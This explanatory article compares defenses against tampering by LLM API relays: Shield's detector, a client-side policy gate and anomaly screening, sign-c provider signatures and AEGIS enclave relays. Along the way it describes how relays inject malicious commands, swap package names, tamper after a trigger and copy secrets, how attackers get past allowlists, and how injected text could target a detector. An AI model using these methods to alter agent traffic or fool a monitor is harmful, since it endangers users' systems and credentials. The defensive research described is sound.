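Each meta-prompt also names a single risk. The bias tests used a prompt about bias, the privacy tests used one about privacy, and so on, so the detector's prompt always named the right kind of attack. A provider wouldn't know in advance which kind to name. It could run all four prompts on every message, which would take more computation and raise more false alarms, or combine them into one, but the paper tests neither option.

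This makes it hard to accept the description of Shield as "threat-agnostic", which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) kept in the later version, *POSTER*. The 2023 paper mentions an intruder who changes a link in a drafted email to point to a phishing site, but none of the four prompts covers links. The design is general in that a provider can always write another prompt, but someone has to think of the harm first. Liu found the same limit with the two general-purpose models. Their verdicts depended on the question they were given, and they missed whole classes of attack that it didn't cover.

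Finally, the detector is a language model that reads text written by the attacker, so the attacker can aim injected instructions at the detector as well as at the chatbot. Shield's meta-prompts label the application's text but don't warn the model against obeying instructions inside it. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that marks untrusted text, and credits the markings with helping the monitor resist manipulation. None of the attacks on Shield was written to get past its detector. In tests from 2025 and 2026, including those by Jia and colleagues and those in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), defenses have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks.

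## Signing at the provider and sealing the relay

Shield needs a model's judgment because a store's chatbot is supposed to change messages. A relay is supposed to pass them on unchanged, so its tampering is easier to define. For example, a coding agent shouldn't run a command that the model didn't write. Researchers in 2026 tried to prevent such tampering with checks on the user's computer, signatures from the model's provider, and relays that run inside protected hardware.

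### Checks on the user's computer

Liu and colleagues, who found nine relays injecting malicious code, also tested three defenses that users can install on their own. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the rates from their full paper, all of which come from synthetic commands, not live traffic.

The strictest defense is a policy gate, which blocks any shell command that downloads from a domain or installs a package not on an approved list. The gate stopped all 500 samples in which a relay had replaced a command and all 500 in which a relay had swapped a package name, such as "reqeusts" for "requests". It also blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. The gate has to check packages as well as domains, because a misspelled package can come from the same trusted repository as the real one.

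An attacker who knows about the gate can host the malicious file on an approved domain, or plant a script that a harmless-looking command later runs. These attacks got past the gate in every sample. Fu and colleagues also found that an allowlist gave Claude Code only partial protection against forged calls.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random its arguments look. At a setting that flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89.0% of replaced commands but only about half of the package swaps and about half of the attacks that waited for a trigger. When Liu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of replaced commands and almost no package swaps, because a package name with two letters transposed looks nearly normal.

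The third defense is an append-only log that records each request and response, along with the relay's address and a hash of the response. The log doesn't prevent tampering, but after an incident the user can use it to work out which sessions went through a bad relay. The hash is computed from the response that arrived, so it can't show whether the model wrote something different.

The other two defenses have the same limitation, because the user's computer never receives the model's original response. Shield's detector has an advantage because it can compare an edited answer with the original.

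More elaborate software on the user's side doesn't solve this either. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Luo and colleagues tested their relay against CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads. CaMeL cut the attack's success rate to 14.5%, but the agents finished only 37.9% of their users' tasks, down from 87.2%. A single change to the attack raised its success rate to 50.1%.

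### How sign-c works

Liu and colleagues concluded that the remedy is a signature from the provider, modeled on DKIM, which lets a mail server sign outgoing email so that the recipient can check it after it has passed through other servers. In May 2026 Luo and colleagues built such a scheme, called sign-c. It consists of a gateway in front of the model and a small program called a shim beside the agent. The agent sends its traffic through the shim, and neither the agent nor the model needs changes.

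For each response, the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the query, c is the part of the response that the agent will execute, and H is a hash function. The function κ (kappa) keeps only the parts of a message that determine execution. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that shows the agent why the model stopped writing. The shim recomputes b from what it received and passes the response to the agent only if the result matches the signed b and the signature is valid.

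Suppose the model responds to a request to repair a script with this tool call:

```
{"id": "call_7", "name": "run",
 "arguments": {"command": "pip install requests", "timeout": 60}}
```

An honest relay reads the message and writes it out again, which happens to change the order of the fields:

```
{"name": "run", "id": "call_7",
 "arguments": {"timeout": 60, "command": "pip install requests"}}
```

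The bytes are different, but field order has no meaning in JSON. κ puts both versions into the same form, so H(κ(c)) is the same and the shim accepts the call. If a dishonest relay changes "requests" to "reqeusts", the hash no longer matches, and the shim rejects the call before the agent runs anything. The relay can't sign a new hash without the gateway's private key.

A signature over the raw bytes would have rejected the honest version too. Luo and colleagues compared choices of what to sign on 439 pairs of responses from the APPS programming exercises. Signing the bytes caused false rejections when even one field moved, and signing the surrounding explanation caused every reformatted response to be rejected. Signing less than the full tool call let tampering go undetected.

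A relay might also delete the signature so that the response appears to the agent to come from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, and the rule that this provider always signs. This practice, called pinning, lets the shim treat a missing signature as a failure. The relay can then only block the message, which the user will notice.

The key must reach the shim by a route the relay doesn't control, either directly from the provider's website or packaged with the shim. This protection fails if the relay's operator also supplies the shim. Shield has the same weakness when the store supplies the code that checks signatures.

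Including the session, turn and query in b prevents replay. Suppose that in turn 3 the model outputs a command for the agent to delete a temporary folder, and the relay delivers that command again in turn 7. The old signature is genuine, but it covers t = 3, so the shim rejects it at t = 7. Shield's session number alone would not prevent this replay.

### What sign-c leaves unsigned

On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c reduced the relay attack's success rate from 74.6% to 0%. It also rejected all 353 tampered APPS responses and all 58 tampered Django fixes that the researchers replayed. Any correctly built signature scheme should do this, so the results mainly show that the software works. Luo and colleagues ran both the relay and the signing gateway, and no model provider took part.

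The scheme, including encryption, added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. The percentage would be higher for faster replies, but even for a one-second reply it would be about 0.3%, too little for a user to notice.

None of the 694 untampered AgentDojo responses was falsely rejected. Luo and colleagues say this result covers only reordered fields and changed whitespace on one relay program, new-api. They didn't test streamed responses that a relay reassembles, or conversion between providers' formats, which relays routinely do. κ is a fixed rule, so a conversion it doesn't allow for would cause a false rejection every time. For example, κ includes each tool call's identifier, so a relay that assigned new identifiers while converting would presumably have all its tool calls rejected, even if it hadn't tampered with them.

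Agents protected by sign-c finished 80.9% of their tasks, compared with 87.2% when nobody attacked. Most of the difference came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the rate fell from 95.2% to 76.2%. Those rates match 20 and 16 tasks out of 21, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

For the shopper, the biggest limitation is that κ omits ordinary prose. An answer comparing bananas and pears contains no tool calls, so κ keeps only its finish reason. A relay could replace an even-handed comparison with praise for bananas, and the signature would still be valid.

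The user's question may also be exposed to tampering. Luo and colleagues define κ by tool calls and the finish reason, neither of which appears in a typed question, so it isn't clear how much of the question's wording the signature covers. This matters because rewriting requests on their way to the model redirected agents on 98.9% of tasks in Agent Security Bench, more than rewriting responses did.

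An optional encryption layer deals with both problems. It encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. If the relay changes the encrypted text, decryption fails. With this layer on, a relay can't slant the shopping answer, whereas Shield would depend on its detector to detect the change. But the store's chatbot couldn't use this layer, because it has to read the question to know which fruits to look up.

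### How AEGIS seals a relay

Shield and sign-c both require the model's provider to run something new. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues described in June 2026, instead requires the relay's operator to do so. It leaves logins, billing and the choice of provider account on the operator's ordinary machine, but runs the code that handles messages in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change.

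Before sending a message, a program on the user's computer requests the enclave's attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program the enclave is running. The statement contains a hash of that program, called its measurement, which must match the one the user expects. It also contains a random number that the user's program has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an old statement, and a hash of the current connection's certificate, so the operator can't use a statement from a genuine enclave elsewhere. If any of these checks fails, the user's program doesn't send the message.

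If they all pass, the enclave forwards the message byte for byte over its own encrypted connection to the provider and returns the response the same way. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured program, so the operator can choose among them but can't add one.

Other attested relays let the user check only after sending a message. By then the relay already has any secret in the message, and an agent may have acted on the first part of a streamed response. These later checks are also easy to get wrong. Phala's *attested routing*, the documentation for a commercial gateway that issues signed receipts, warns that finding the word "verified" in a receipt is not the same as checking its signature.

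Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS against the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues defined: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, tampering only after a trigger, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary relay and none worked on AEGIS. The four results amount to one, because each attack requires the operator to have the message in readable form.

For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, measured with a local stand-in for the provider that answered instantly. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds outside the enclave, so the enclave's protection added about 2 milliseconds. A one-megabyte message took 52 milliseconds and a four-megabyte message took 183. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

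### What AEGIS asks users to trust

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, so somebody has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the message-handling code to 851 lines for this reason. A user can rebuild the program from its source and check that the measurement matches. The operator also has to record each release in a public log, which makes it hard to secretly give one user a different version.

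To test whether AI coding agents could review the code, the researchers planted ten violations in it. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. The results are encouraging, but an operator hiding a back door would try harder to disguise it than the researchers did with their test cases.

Users also have to trust the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Xie and colleagues' threat model excludes physical attacks on it and side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, and earlier researchers have reconstructed the text of streamed answers from that information alone.

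AEGIS's protection ends at the next service in the chain. In one test it forwarded requests to OpenRouter, which reads them as plain text. A provider's signature would have stayed valid along the whole route. But AEGIS works without any action by the provider, and the prototype completed all 300 test requests sent through OpenAI's, OpenRouter's and Google's existing interfaces.

AEGIS needs a willing operator, and one who makes money by stealing credentials won't install it. But AEGIS lets honest operators prove that they can't tamper with messages, so users can refuse to deal with the others.

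### Whether providers sign responses

No major provider is known to sign its responses. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of none that did so in its tool-calling interface, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, had no signing feature either. The October revision of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still treats signed responses as something providers have yet to offer.

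Signing responses would probably take providers little effort. Luo and colleagues propose that providers add one header, a labeled line of metadata, to each response and publish the matching key on their websites. Software that doesn't recognize the header would ignore it. Providers may not have adopted signing because they are in no hurry to make cut-price resellers safer to use.

There is no sign that Shield inspired either scheme. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues cite Jiang et al. (2023). The design of sign-c follows DKIM, and AEGIS is a response to the attacks Liu and colleagues described.

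### Why exact checks suit relays

| | Shield | sign-c | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The user's question and the approved answer, exactly; the application's changes, by a model's judgment | Tool calls and the finish reason; the whole message body with encryption on | The whole exchange, as far as the next service |
| Who must cooperate | Provider, application, user's software | Provider, user's software | Relay operator, user's software |
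| What users must trust | Provider, keys, their own software, the detector | Provider, pinned keys, the shim | Provider, enclave hardware, audited relay code, web certificates, their own software |
| May the intermediary edit? | Yes, if the detector approves | Formatting and unsigned prose; only routing details with encryption on | No |

An exact check needs a rule that separates permitted changes from forbidden ones. For a relay, the rule can simply forbid changes to the commands, or any changes at all. Nobody has written such a rule for a store's chatbot, because the same added sentence about bananas can be useful product information or a paid promotion.

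Running the whole chatbot in an enclave wouldn't supply the rule. The shopper would learn which program had assembled the prompt, and if the system prompt were part of the measured program, an auditor could find the sentence favoring bananas. But as Xie and colleagues point out, attesting a program that reshapes messages proves only that it ran. The store's prices and product descriptions also change too often to include in a fixed measurement, so a person or a model would still have to decide whether the chatbot's additions were fair.
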